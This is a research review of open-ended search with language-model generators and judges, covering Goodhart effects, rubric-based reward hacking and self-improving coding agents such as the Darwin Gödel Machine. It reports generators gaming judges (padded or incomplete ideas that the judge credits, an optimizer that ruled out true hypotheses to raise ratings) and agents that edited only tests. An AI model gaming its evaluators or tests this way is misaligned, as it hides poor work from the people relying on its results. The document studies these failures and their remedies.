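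The cause is partly how a model turns its knowledge into text. It writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and ordinary decoding chooses among the most likely tokens. Luo and colleagues had Llama 2 continue a list of book topics on eighteenth-century world history. The top tokens led to the Enlightenment and to changes in Europe. Tokens ranked between 300th and 2,000th included "Asia", "African" and "Russian", which would have led to other topics. The model's knowledge covered these topics, but ordinary decoding almost never picks tokens ranked that low.

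Their method, Recoding-Decoding, steers the model away from its usual answers in two ways. It begins the prompt with an instruction to relate the answer to a random common noun, and it begins each new sentence with three random letters that start a common English word. For instance, a request for a world history topic might produce "Pasta and the silk road" with "food" and "Pas", or Tibetan sky burials with "sky" and "Tib". A second call then corrects the grammar, which doubles the compute.

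On the battlefield question, the method found 1,307 different battlefields across the world. In another test, its 250 ideas fell into 244 clusters, compared with 35 for ordinary decoding. These are striking cases. According to a later version of the abstract, the method generally produces two to three times as much sustained diversity and creativity. The gain is larger with newer models, and Luo and colleagues found that these models' ordinary answers are less varied than those of older models.

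The comparison differs somewhat from a search because each of the 1,000 requests started afresh, whereas a generator that can see the archive has a chance to avoid repeating it. However, Luo and colleagues report that models repeat themselves when users keep asking for more, and that methods designed to make small batches diverse start repeating over longer runs. Random letters delay repetition much longer because they don't depend on the model to produce something different.

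They also don't distinguish a good idea from a strange one, so a search would still need a judge, and the judge might undo the gain. Luo and colleagues left fact-checking out of their correction step because a model that checks facts can easily turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. A judge with the same tendency would reject the 1,288 less obvious battlefields and keep the 19.

### Generator, judge or sample?

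In the Picbreeder experiment, random mutation supplied the candidates for people and models alike, and people built the wider archive, so the generator can't be the main reason the models' archive was narrower. The models' choices are a more likely cause, but the procedures also differed. People could browse beyond the first screen, stop after one generation or pursue a promising picture for hundreds, while the models always had 20 generations.

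When a language model writes the candidates, the generator alone can make them similar. Nobody judged the battlefields before they were counted, and the judge in *TerraLingua* had no influence on the notes. A system like OMNI-EPIC, which uses language models to both generate and judge candidates, is exposed to both problems. A stricter judge could reject the repeats, but it would then accept fewer and fewer candidates, and the archive would saturate instead of filling with similar entries.

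The effect of the sample of the archive that each agent sees is harder to assess. In the Picbreeder experiment, 60 of the 100 pictures were selected through earlier ratings or branching, so a favourite was more likely to appear again and gain more descendants. The original site also displayed its top-rated and most-branched images, yet the human archive stayed varied, so such a display doesn't necessarily make an archive collapse. It could still amplify a preference that all the visitors share, and that risk is greater when they are copies of one model. Earle and colleagues varied random choices, memory and personas but not the make-up of the sample. Drawing all 100 pictures at random would be a simple test of its effect.

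Hiding the archive reduced variety in one *TerraLingua* condition. Agents who could write notes but not see any mostly wrote the same things again. The share of highly novel notes fell from 0.21 to 0.12 per cent, and the longest chains of influence shortened from 175 notes to 51.

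## What happens when a generator is optimized against the judge?

Researchers usually test a judge on candidates that were not selected for its high ratings. But a search keeps the candidates that the judge rates highly, so it collects ones the judge overrates along with good ones.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose a judge scores $N$ candidates and the search keeps the top one. Put judged and true value on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. A candidate with judged value $j$ then has an average true value of $\rho j$. If $m(N)$ is the expected highest of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution,

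$$\mathbb{E}[\text{judged value of the winner}] = m(N), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{true value of the winner}] = \rho\, m(N)$$

For $\rho = 0.5$, this gives:

| Candidates | Judged value of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The candidate the judge rates highest has a true value of half its score, and the gap between the two grows with the number of candidates. That true value also rises with more candidates, but slowly. This judge needs almost 600 candidates to find one as good as a perfect judge would find among 10.

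If $\rho$ were zero, extra candidates would add nothing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's and found a rank correlation of 0.01 for surprise. The story the model rated most surprising out of 1,000 would therefore probably surprise readers no more than one drawn at random.

Averaging several calls raises $\rho$, but only up to a limit. Suppose a call's score is the sum of the true value, a bias that all calls share (such as a liking for ornate prose) and noise that differs from call to call, with variances of 1, 1 and 2. A single call's score correlates with the true value at 0.5, and the average of $k$ calls at $1/\sqrt{2 + 2/k}$. Five calls reach 0.65, and no number of calls can exceed 0.71. Even with the noise gone, the winner's high score is due as much to the shared bias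 as to its true value.

### When the correlation breaks down

In this model, selecting harder never lowers the true value. In practice it can, because $\rho$ was measured on a particular set of candidates and the search moves away from them. For example, longer research plans may ordinarily be better because they cover more. But a generator rewarded for length will soon write plans longer than any in the original sample, and the extra length will be padding. The texts that Bradley and colleagues evolved may be a real example, since people agreed less with the language model about those it rated near the maximum.

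This is a form of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Zhang and colleagues cite the law as a problem for hand-written measures of novelty and propose language models as a way around it, but a model's verdict is also a measure. OMNI's Crafter experiments could not reveal this weakness because the tasks came from a fixed list and nothing in the system adapted to the judge.

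*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) evolved images that a neural network trained to sort photographs into categories would classify with high confidence, keeping the best image so far for each category. People saw only noise or abstract patterns in the results. One version of the experiment drew its images with the same kind of small network as Picbreeder. The classifier could recognize pictures that Picbreeder's visitors had evolved, but it no longer agreed with people about images that it had selected itself. The uninterpretable grey patterns in the Picbreeder replication may be a milder case of the same problem.

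*Motif* (2023) turned a language model's preferences into a reward for an agent playing NetHack, a dungeon game that reports events in short text messages. Llama 2 70B compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained a reward function on its choices. For instance, Llama preferred a message about a staircase to one about solid stone, because a staircase may lead to progress. To see what behaviour the reward might encourage, the researchers looked at the highest-reward messages in a held-out set. This is a quick way to spot odd preferences, but it can't show what an agent will do to make a favoured message appear.

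### Hypotheses that a program can check

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, optimized a generator of research hypotheses against a judge. Each hypothesis claims that some change helps more, or less, when a certain condition holds. A program could check every hypothesis using two published tables of machine-learning results, NAS-Bench-201 for network designs and HPOBench for training settings. Only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201 are true.

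Claude Opus 5.5 rated sets of ten hypotheses for novelty and quality, each from 1 to 10. An optimizer, also Opus, then rewrote the instructions and workflow around the generator to raise the total. It had three rounds with three attempts in each, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the generator and NAS-Bench-201 as the subject. Yang and Shi then applied the result unchanged to two other generators and to HPOBench. The table compares it with simply asking for ten hypotheses:

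| Generator | Subject | Rating, simple request | Rating, optimized | True, simple request | True, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | NAS-Bench-201 | n/a | n/a | 79% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | NAS-Bench-201 | 8.25 | 8.88 | 87% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | NAS-Bench-201 | 8.04 | 8.63 | 69% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | HPOBench | 8.12 | 9.17 | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HPOBench | 8.17 | 9.96 | 90% | 42% |
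| GPT-6 Astra | HPOBench | 8.33 | 8.63 | 89% | 35% |

The ratings rose every time, while the share of true hypotheses fell by between 46 and 68 per cent. The judge had shown some skill in an earlier screen of 72 runs, where its quality rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of true hypotheses, close to the $\rho$ of 0.5 in the calculation above. But it gave higher novelty ratings to hypotheses that other models rated unlikely, and many unlikely hypotheses are unlikely because they are false.

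The optimizer exploited this by forbidding the two types of claim that were most often true, on the ground that experts find them obvious. On HPOBench, claims of the remaining type were also true less often, at 35 to 43 per cent compared with 80 to 96 per cent for the simple request. These results come from one optimizer run, so they don't show how often such a collapse happens.

Selection by a model also helped in one case. Sonnet drafted 30 hypotheses and then, in a separate call, picked ten, with instructions to keep those it believed but expected other models to doubt. The share of true hypotheses rose from 79 to 83 per cent, and the kept hypotheses were true more often than a panel of other Claude models had expected. However, the optimizer that designed this step had been rewarded for claims that the tables confirmed, not for a judge's ratings. The gain also comes from one generator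 and one table, and depends on a few hypotheses that recur across runs. The wording of the rule does not explain the gain, because Sonnet did not favour claims it believed. When Yang and Shi asked it separately how likely each claim was, it rated 27 per cent of the kept hypotheses at least 55 per cent likely, compared with 45 per cent of the rejected ones.

### Training on a model's verdicts

Yang and Shi changed only what surrounds the generator, whereas Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained the generator itself. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to produce more answers like those it had accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but only about 20 per cent of the answers were correct both before and after training. When Zhou rewarded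 correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth did not widen, and accuracy rose slightly.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. When the models could reason, they answered 76 to 88 per cent of questions correctly, and after training the judge overstated their accuracy by only about 9 to 13 points. The judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. The gap can be much larger in open-ended search, where most candidates are not worth keeping. If only one candidate in ten deserves a place in the archive, the judge's acceptance rate can be up to 90 points too high.

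A separate judge doesn't remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions. A judge graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and gave credit for each criterion met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in the training, graded the same answers.

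With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three outside models rejected 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria at the start of medical training and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The two judges made similar mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

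Even when the generator was trained against the stronger judge, models that compared answers without the rubric preferred the untrained generator's answers. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A judge can therefore apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse work if the criteria omit something important. OMNI-EPIC's judge accepts a task that meets any one of five criteria, so a generator trained against it would only need to learn to meet the easiest one.

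### What human raters found

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the untrained model as the grader. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the untrained model's for 70 per cent of the research goals.

The grader had two advantages that a judge of interestingness lacks. It was given requirements extracted from the published paper behind each goal, which were hidden from the generator. It also only had to decide whether a plan met those requirements, because Goel and colleagues leave judgments of novelty and value to the researchers who set the goals. Even so, plans grew much longer in early experiments, and the team had to limit their length.

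Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a generator of research ideas, which learned to exploit a series of judges. It wrote ideas that were too long, too vague, or specific but irrelevant, and it submitted incomplete ideas that the judge filled in itself and then credited. Their final judge, in which several agents debate each idea, made no false acceptances on 177 ideas labelled by seven experts. When a single model call judged the ideas, 15 per cent of those it accepted were false acceptances.

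Salimi and colleagues also report that experts rated the trained generator above earlier systems on 30 unsolved questions. The judge's perfect score is less informative than it looks, because they tried over fifty prompting strategies and compared changes to the judge on the same 177 ideas. Choosing the best of many judges on one test overstates that judge's quality, just as choosing the best of many candidates does. The judge also accepts an idea only if it matches the abstract of a published paper, which rewards rediscovery more than novelty.

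In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict which of two papers would receive more citations. It chose correctly on 81 per cent of pairs from 2025, after its training period. They then trained idea generators against the judge and evaluated the ideas with three other models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, rather than human raters. These models preferred the larger generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time.

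But the win rate was already 73 per cent when the judge was the original model, which had not been trained on citations, so nearly three-quarters of the gain above an even split came without that training. Perhaps the original model's judgment is good enough, or perhaps training against any model produces a style that other models rate highly. Only human ratings or a test of the ideas could show which explanation is right, and Tong and colleagues list their reliance on model evaluators as a limitation.

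There is some reason to suspect that the generator would learn to exploit the judge's preferences in style. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), standard judges compared sections of academic papers written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 with sections written by human experts. They preferred the models' sections in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, and in every case when they used a model-written rubric. Training a generator against such judges would presumably strengthen whatever qualities they already overrate.

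### How hard each kind of search pushes

A judge that only filters candidates applies the least pressure. OMNI-EPIC's judge rejected only 1 of 23 tasks. In the normal model above, dropping the lowest-rated of every 23 candidates raises the average judged value of the rest by about 0.09 and, with $\rho = 0.5$, the average true value by about 0.04, so a judge that rejects so few candidates can do little good or harm. Picking the best of many candidates is a stronger filter, and Zhou found that it could widen the gap between judged and true quality in code and competition mathematics without training.

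Selecting over generations raises the judged value much more than filtering once with the same number of calls. Suppose that each generation breeds ten variants of the last winner and that a variant inherits its parent's judged value plus a random step. After 20 generations, the judged value has risen by about 31 standard deviations of a single step. Even if a step is only a fifth of the spread in an ordinary batch, the search ends up more than six standard deviations above that batch's average, while a single filter over the same 200 candidates would reach 2.75. An ordinary batch contains practically no candidates six standard deviations out, so a correlation measured on it is a poor guide to how the judge performs on such candidates.

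A search that varies instructions can also optimize harder against the judge than you would expect from the number of candidates. Yang and Shi's optimizer had only nine attempts, but one sentence in a prompt can rule out whole types of hypothesis.

Gradient training adjusts the generator's weights so that highly rated outputs become more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared it with picking the best of $n$ outputs, using a "gold-standard" model in place of human raters. The relationship between the optimized score and the gold score was similar for both methods, which suggests that the risk depends more on how far the search has raised the judge's score than on the method used. But training can continue for thousands of steps and its effects stay in the generator, whereas removing a bad best-of-$n$ filter restores the original output.

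OMNI-EPIC never retrains its generator, but the tasks its judge accepts enter an archive and become examples for later proposals, so the judge's mistaken preferences can still build up.

### Do the remedies work?

Grading a search with a different judge from the one that steers it helps to detect exploitation of the steering judge. In the runs Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini, that judge's score rose almost to the end and showed no sign of exploitation, while the outside panel's score levelled off. But the grader must not overrate the same things as the steering judge. When Yang and Shi asked GPT-6 Astra to grade the optimized hypotheses, it also rated them more novel than those from the simple request, but it rated their quality lower, so the total hardly rose. Reporting the two ratings separately would have revealed the lower quality, which the total hid.

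Pooling judges from different model families gives partial protection. After Zhou's training, the generator's own judge accepted 91 per cent of its wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that all had to agree accepted 55 per cent, up from 44 per cent before training. The generator had never trained against the Llama and Gemma judges, so it had learned to exploit a weakness the families share. Training directly against the pooled verdict didn't solve the problem either.

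Changing the judge during a run should make it harder for a generator to learn any one judge's weaknesses. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that drops a random subset of the rubric's criteria at every training step. Its own method repairs flaws in rubrics before training starts. Neither method removes a bias shared by all the criteria or judges. Rewriting a judge's instructions may also stop helping. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports six rounds of calibration, and changing the rubric's content in rounds two to five brought no progress. It concludes that a judge should not have the final say when a deterministic check is available.

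Changing what the judge does worked better in Zhou's experiments. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1 per cent of wrong answers instead of 72 per cent. This method depends on the question having one correct answer. A judge of interestingness could write down what the archive lacks before it sees a candidate, but it would then reject finds it could not have described in advance, and those may be the best ones.

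Human spot checks are the most direct test, provided they cover the right candidates. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) optimized prompts against Llama 3.3's ratings and had ten people compare outputs on 20 examples where the judge's scores differed. On average, 87 per cent of them agreed with the judge. This is encouraging for light optimization, though the sample is small. In a long search, people should look mainly at the highest-rated recent finds, since a random sample from the archive would include many finds made before the search had adapted to the judge.

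Stopping early can limit the damage, but the right time to stop varies. In the medical runs that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, performance on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions against a proxy reward. The model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through the 476 steps, while the proxy reward rose.

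Another way to hold training back is to penalize the generator for moving far from its starting point, but *Scaling Laws* found that this penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that point.

Someone has to measure the peak independently to stop there. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. It compares the probabilities the generator assigns to rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its context, and it peaked within 100 steps of the outside panel's score in all four main runs. The signal requires a written rubric, which a judge of interestingness may not have. If a human check shows that the judge has started to reward the wrong things, an open-ended search can instead restore its archive to its state at the last check and resume with a different judge.

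## Do stepping stones help when a language model writes the changes?

Keeping an archive is worthwhile only if weak finds sometimes lead to strong ones. Lehman and Stanley's stepping-stone hypothesis is falsifiable. It predicts that, with equal resources, a search that keeps different but low-scoring finds and builds on them gets further than a greedy search, which always builds on its best find so far. The resources must be equal because a search with an archive uses some of them on finds that lead nowhere.

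The hypothesis assumes that the early steps towards a good solution often don't resemble it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which introduced the predecessor of Enhanced POET, adds that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will be stepping stones. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps a search choose a direction.

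Much of the early evidence comes from simulated robots. Besides the maze experiments, *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists work on virtual creatures, soft robots and neural networks in which searching for a varied collection of solutions found a better single solution than searching only for the best one. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020), for example, three algorithms produced walking robots, and the quality diversity method found the fastest one.

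### Picbreeder's images as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the idea on pictures. They used six Picbreeder images as targets, including the skull, which they failed to reproduce. The search ran Picbreeder's own algorithm with a population of 150 images instead of 15 and scored each image by how closely its pixels matched the target's. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

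| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | n/a |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | n/a |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | n/a |

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to scoring images by their likeness to the target. The length of the original path doesn't explain them, since the warp took only five generations on Picbreeder and no run reproduced it. The first seven or so generations in the eye's original history look nothing like an eye, and the visitor chose them for their own appeal. A search that rewards likeness discards such images and assembles the target piece by piece, which produces larger networks. The networks that reproduced the crescent averaged about 20 functions and 26 connections, while the original had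 seven of each. A more accurate measure of likeness would make the problem worse, since it would penalize the early images even more.

A weakness of the experiment is that the targets were chosen after the fact. Picbreeder's visitors never had to reach a skull and might have been just as pleased with something else. Woolley and Stanley say that evolving the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible, even for a person. The results therefore show that likeness to the target is a poor guide to stepping stones, but not that a search without a target would reach any particular image more reliably.

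A fairer comparison keeps the target and changes only whether the search preserves variety. Earle and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding quality diversity helped to reproduce known Picbreeder images. They also note that gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's connections at once, works well when the network's structure is fixed in advance. A target therefore hurts when a search can only make small random changes and has to judge each one by its likeness to the target, but it is not always a handicap.

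### Agents that rewrite their own code

A language model can read a program, guess why it failed and write a sensible repair instead of making random changes, so it might not need weak intermediate steps at all. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an archive still helps. Its search uses a benchmark score, whereas OMNI, which Jenny Zhang also led, uses a language model as the judge.

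The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and measures the result. Its candidates are coding agents, programs that give a language model tools and instructions for editing software. The search changes only the code around the language model.

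The first agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the program chooses a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 reads a record of the parent's failure on a task and proposes one improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, and the program then tests the copy on the benchmark.

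Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. A new agent first attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40 per cent and ranks among the top two is tested on 200 tasks in total. Both benchmarks score each solution exactly by running a test suite, but an agent's overall score is an estimate, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

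Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score. The program then picks parents at random with probabilities proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solved and $n_i$ is the number of its working children. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has rarely built on. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent with no children that solves only a fifth of its tasks gets 0.047, so the two have almost the same chance.

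### Archive against greedy search

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds and compared it with three reduced versions. The table gives the best agent's score in per cent:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent (greedy) | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Archive, but the starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
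| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The greedy version is the right comparison for testing the hypothesis, and the archive search scored 10.3 points higher than it on SWE-bench and 8 points higher on Polyglot. The last row makes the archive look indispensable, but the search in that row always builds on the latest agent, so it has to continue from a change even when the change made the agent worse.

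For the same number of rounds, a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the version without an archive and the version in which the starting agent wrote every change cost about $10,000 each. Part of the difference arose because more of the full system's new agents could still edit code. About 41 of 80 (51.3 per cent) could do so, compared with 26 (32.5 per cent) in each reduced version. Evaluating an agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so these agents alone account for roughly $14,000 of the full run's cost and $9,000 of each reduced version's. The reduced versions could have run for many more rounds on the same money. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method which keeps improving is worth a higher price than one that stalls, and the version in which the starting agent wrote every change did level off early. Their cost estimates don't cover the greedy version, so its result can't be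 adjusted for cost.

The small benchmarks also exaggerate the winners' scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark instead of 50 tasks, its score dropped from 38.0 to 30.7 per cent, while the starting agent's barely changed, from 14.0 to 14.2. Picking the highest of many noisy scores produces this kind of drop. The 7.3-point drop is nearly as large as the archive's 8-point lead over greedy search. The greedy winner's score would probably drop too, so the lead may be real, but confirming this would require testing both winners on the full benchmark.

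The full system averaged 40.7 per cent over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so it is fairly consistent there. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks.

Its gains carried over unevenly to other models and benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks when it ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only 1.2 points over the starting agent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, so its improvements may mostly have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

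### One line of descent

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent is the most direct evidence for stepping stones. Scores along this line rose from 20 to 50 per cent but fell twice, at rounds 4 and 56, when a new agent did worse than its parent. A greedy search would have abandoned the line at the first drop, but this search later built on the weaker agent both times and produced one that beat all its predecessors.

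The changes along this line are ordinary software engineering. One patch checks whether a proposed solution alters any source file, since an agent sometimes edited only the tests, and allows up to three attempts. Others let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a short passage instead of overwriting the whole file. The final agent also generates several solutions and has a model choose among them. It isn't obvious that any of these changes needed a weak ancestor, but a good idea can have a poor first implementation. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same editing tool performed very differently.

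Chance could also explain the dips. For an agent that truly solves 30 per cent of tasks, a score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so a child as good as its parent will often score a few tasks lower. In that case the ancestor only appeared weak, and the archive was useful because it kept an agent with a misleadingly low score. Testing both agents and their parents again on more tasks would distinguish an unlucky score from a real stepping stone.

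### Does an agent's score predict its descendants?

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving its own program. Wang and colleagues at KAUST question this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025). They found a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and the quality of their descendants.

Their system therefore rates an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 20 of 50 tasks and its three children together solved 30 of 150. Agent B solved 15 of 50, and its three children together solved 75 of 150. The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose A more than twice as often as B, because A's own score is higher and both have three children. Rating by clade puts B ahead, because B's clade solved 45 per cent of its tasks and A's solved 25 per cent.

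The program chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It turns each clade's successes and failures into a probability distribution over the clade's true success rate, draws one random number from each distribution, and builds on the agent whose clade has the highest draw. New agents have a chance of being chosen because a short record leaves a wide distribution. If the program starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, an agent with no descendants that has solved 3 of 10 tasks would draw a higher number than B about one time in five.

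Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew each agent's true clade value could behave as the original Gödel machine would. A real search can only estimate this value from the descendants produced so far. Using this estimate, their system still beat earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot with less computing time. This comparison meets the requirement of equal compute better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's own comparisons do.

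The result supports half of the stepping-stone hypothesis, that a lower-scoring agent can have better descendants than a higher-scoring one. It also shows that a program can discover this with little computation, by generating a few children and counting their successes. But the method doesn't recognise a stepping stone in advance. Until an agent has children, its clade contains only itself, so the program can judge it only by its own score.

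### Successors and their scores

Work in 2026 has extended these systems. Hyperagents, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes briefly, lets the search edit the procedure that makes the changes. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that evolves along with the coding agent and gives a signal on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation.

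Reported scores have risen, but they say little about which method of choosing parents is best. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gathers several of them:

| System | Reported score on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, 2025 | 17 to 53 per cent | A random subset |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | 20 to 50 per cent | A subset of up to 200 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 2025 | 56.7 per cent | 60 |
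| A system by Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 78.3 per cent | 60 |

The systems used different language models, so a better model could account for any of these differences. The first row poses a problem for the stepping-stone hypothesis, because the Self-Improving Coding Agent is the greedy method that Zhang and colleagues imitated. Their imitation reached 39.7 per cent, while the original reached 53 per cent according to its own report. The gap may come from differences in the tasks or the model, or from details of the method that the imitation left out.

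Some of the margins are also tiny. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the fifth-best agent from Group-Evolving Agents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, beats the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent by 58.3 per cent to 56.7. If both figures come from the usual 60 tasks, the difference is one task, with 35 solved against 34.

### What do simple baselines achieve?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparisons omit a simple baseline, which is to ask the starting agent for 80 separate improvements, test them all and keep the best, without building any on another. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for other searches in which language models write programs.

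One baseline, independent sampling, asks the model for a program many times and keeps the best one. The other, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of score, and asks for another batch. The main competing system was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that chooses parent programs based on both score and variety. For Kaggle machine-learning competitions, the competing system was AIDE, which was designed for them. Every method in a test got the same budget.

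| Test | Budget | Independent sampling matched or beat the rival | Sequential sampling matched or beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds, against ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Hard optimization problems, against ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per problem | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Kaggle competitions, against AIDE | 24 hours each | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In a fourth test, the methods designed procedures for getting a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve were indistinguishable, with a probability of 0.49 that the design from a ShinkaEvolve run would beat the design from an independent sampling run. Both methods' designs did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had chosen their best designs using about 100 noisy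 evaluations, and those designs scored more than 10 percentage points lower on new questions.

These results count against elaborate rules for choosing parents, but less clearly against stepping stones. Sequential sampling is also a search with an archive, since it builds on earlier programs whether or not they scored well. On the mathematical problems, it found a better bound than independent sampling on four, a worse one on two and the same one on three. It also did better than independent sampling in seven out of ten Kaggle competitions. Building on earlier programs therefore seems to help somewhat, while ShinkaEvolve's careful choice of which ones to build on added little. Neither baseline is greedy, so the study doesn't compare an archive with always improving the best program.

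ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem because the experiments were expensive, and a single run can be misleading. On packing circles into a square, it reached its published bound in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that a comparison should give every method the same hints.

How the problem was stated mattered more than the search. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The new formulation improved the bound by almost 20 times as much as the search had. People came up with it, and these systems don't look for new formulations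 themselves.

The baselines may also do well because the budgets are too small for long lines of descent to help. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at larger budgets, and cite later work on formal proofs in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But matching ShinkaEvolve at $20 doesn't mean matching the best result. In the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

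### Can a judge recognise a stepping stone in advance?

Hardly any of these tests used a language model to choose what to build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses by scores and number of children, the Huxley-Gödel Machine by the results of existing descendants, and sequential sampling at random. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's reviewer comes closer, but it helps to assess an agent's current work on a task, not what its descendants might do. So even if an archive helps in these systems, that isn't evidence that a judge of interestingness would choose well from it.

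The Darwin Gödel Machine asks a model to judge promise in one step, where the prompt tells o1 to list possible improvements and pick a single "high-impact" one. None of the reduced versions removes this step, so the experiment can't show whether o1 picks better than chance.

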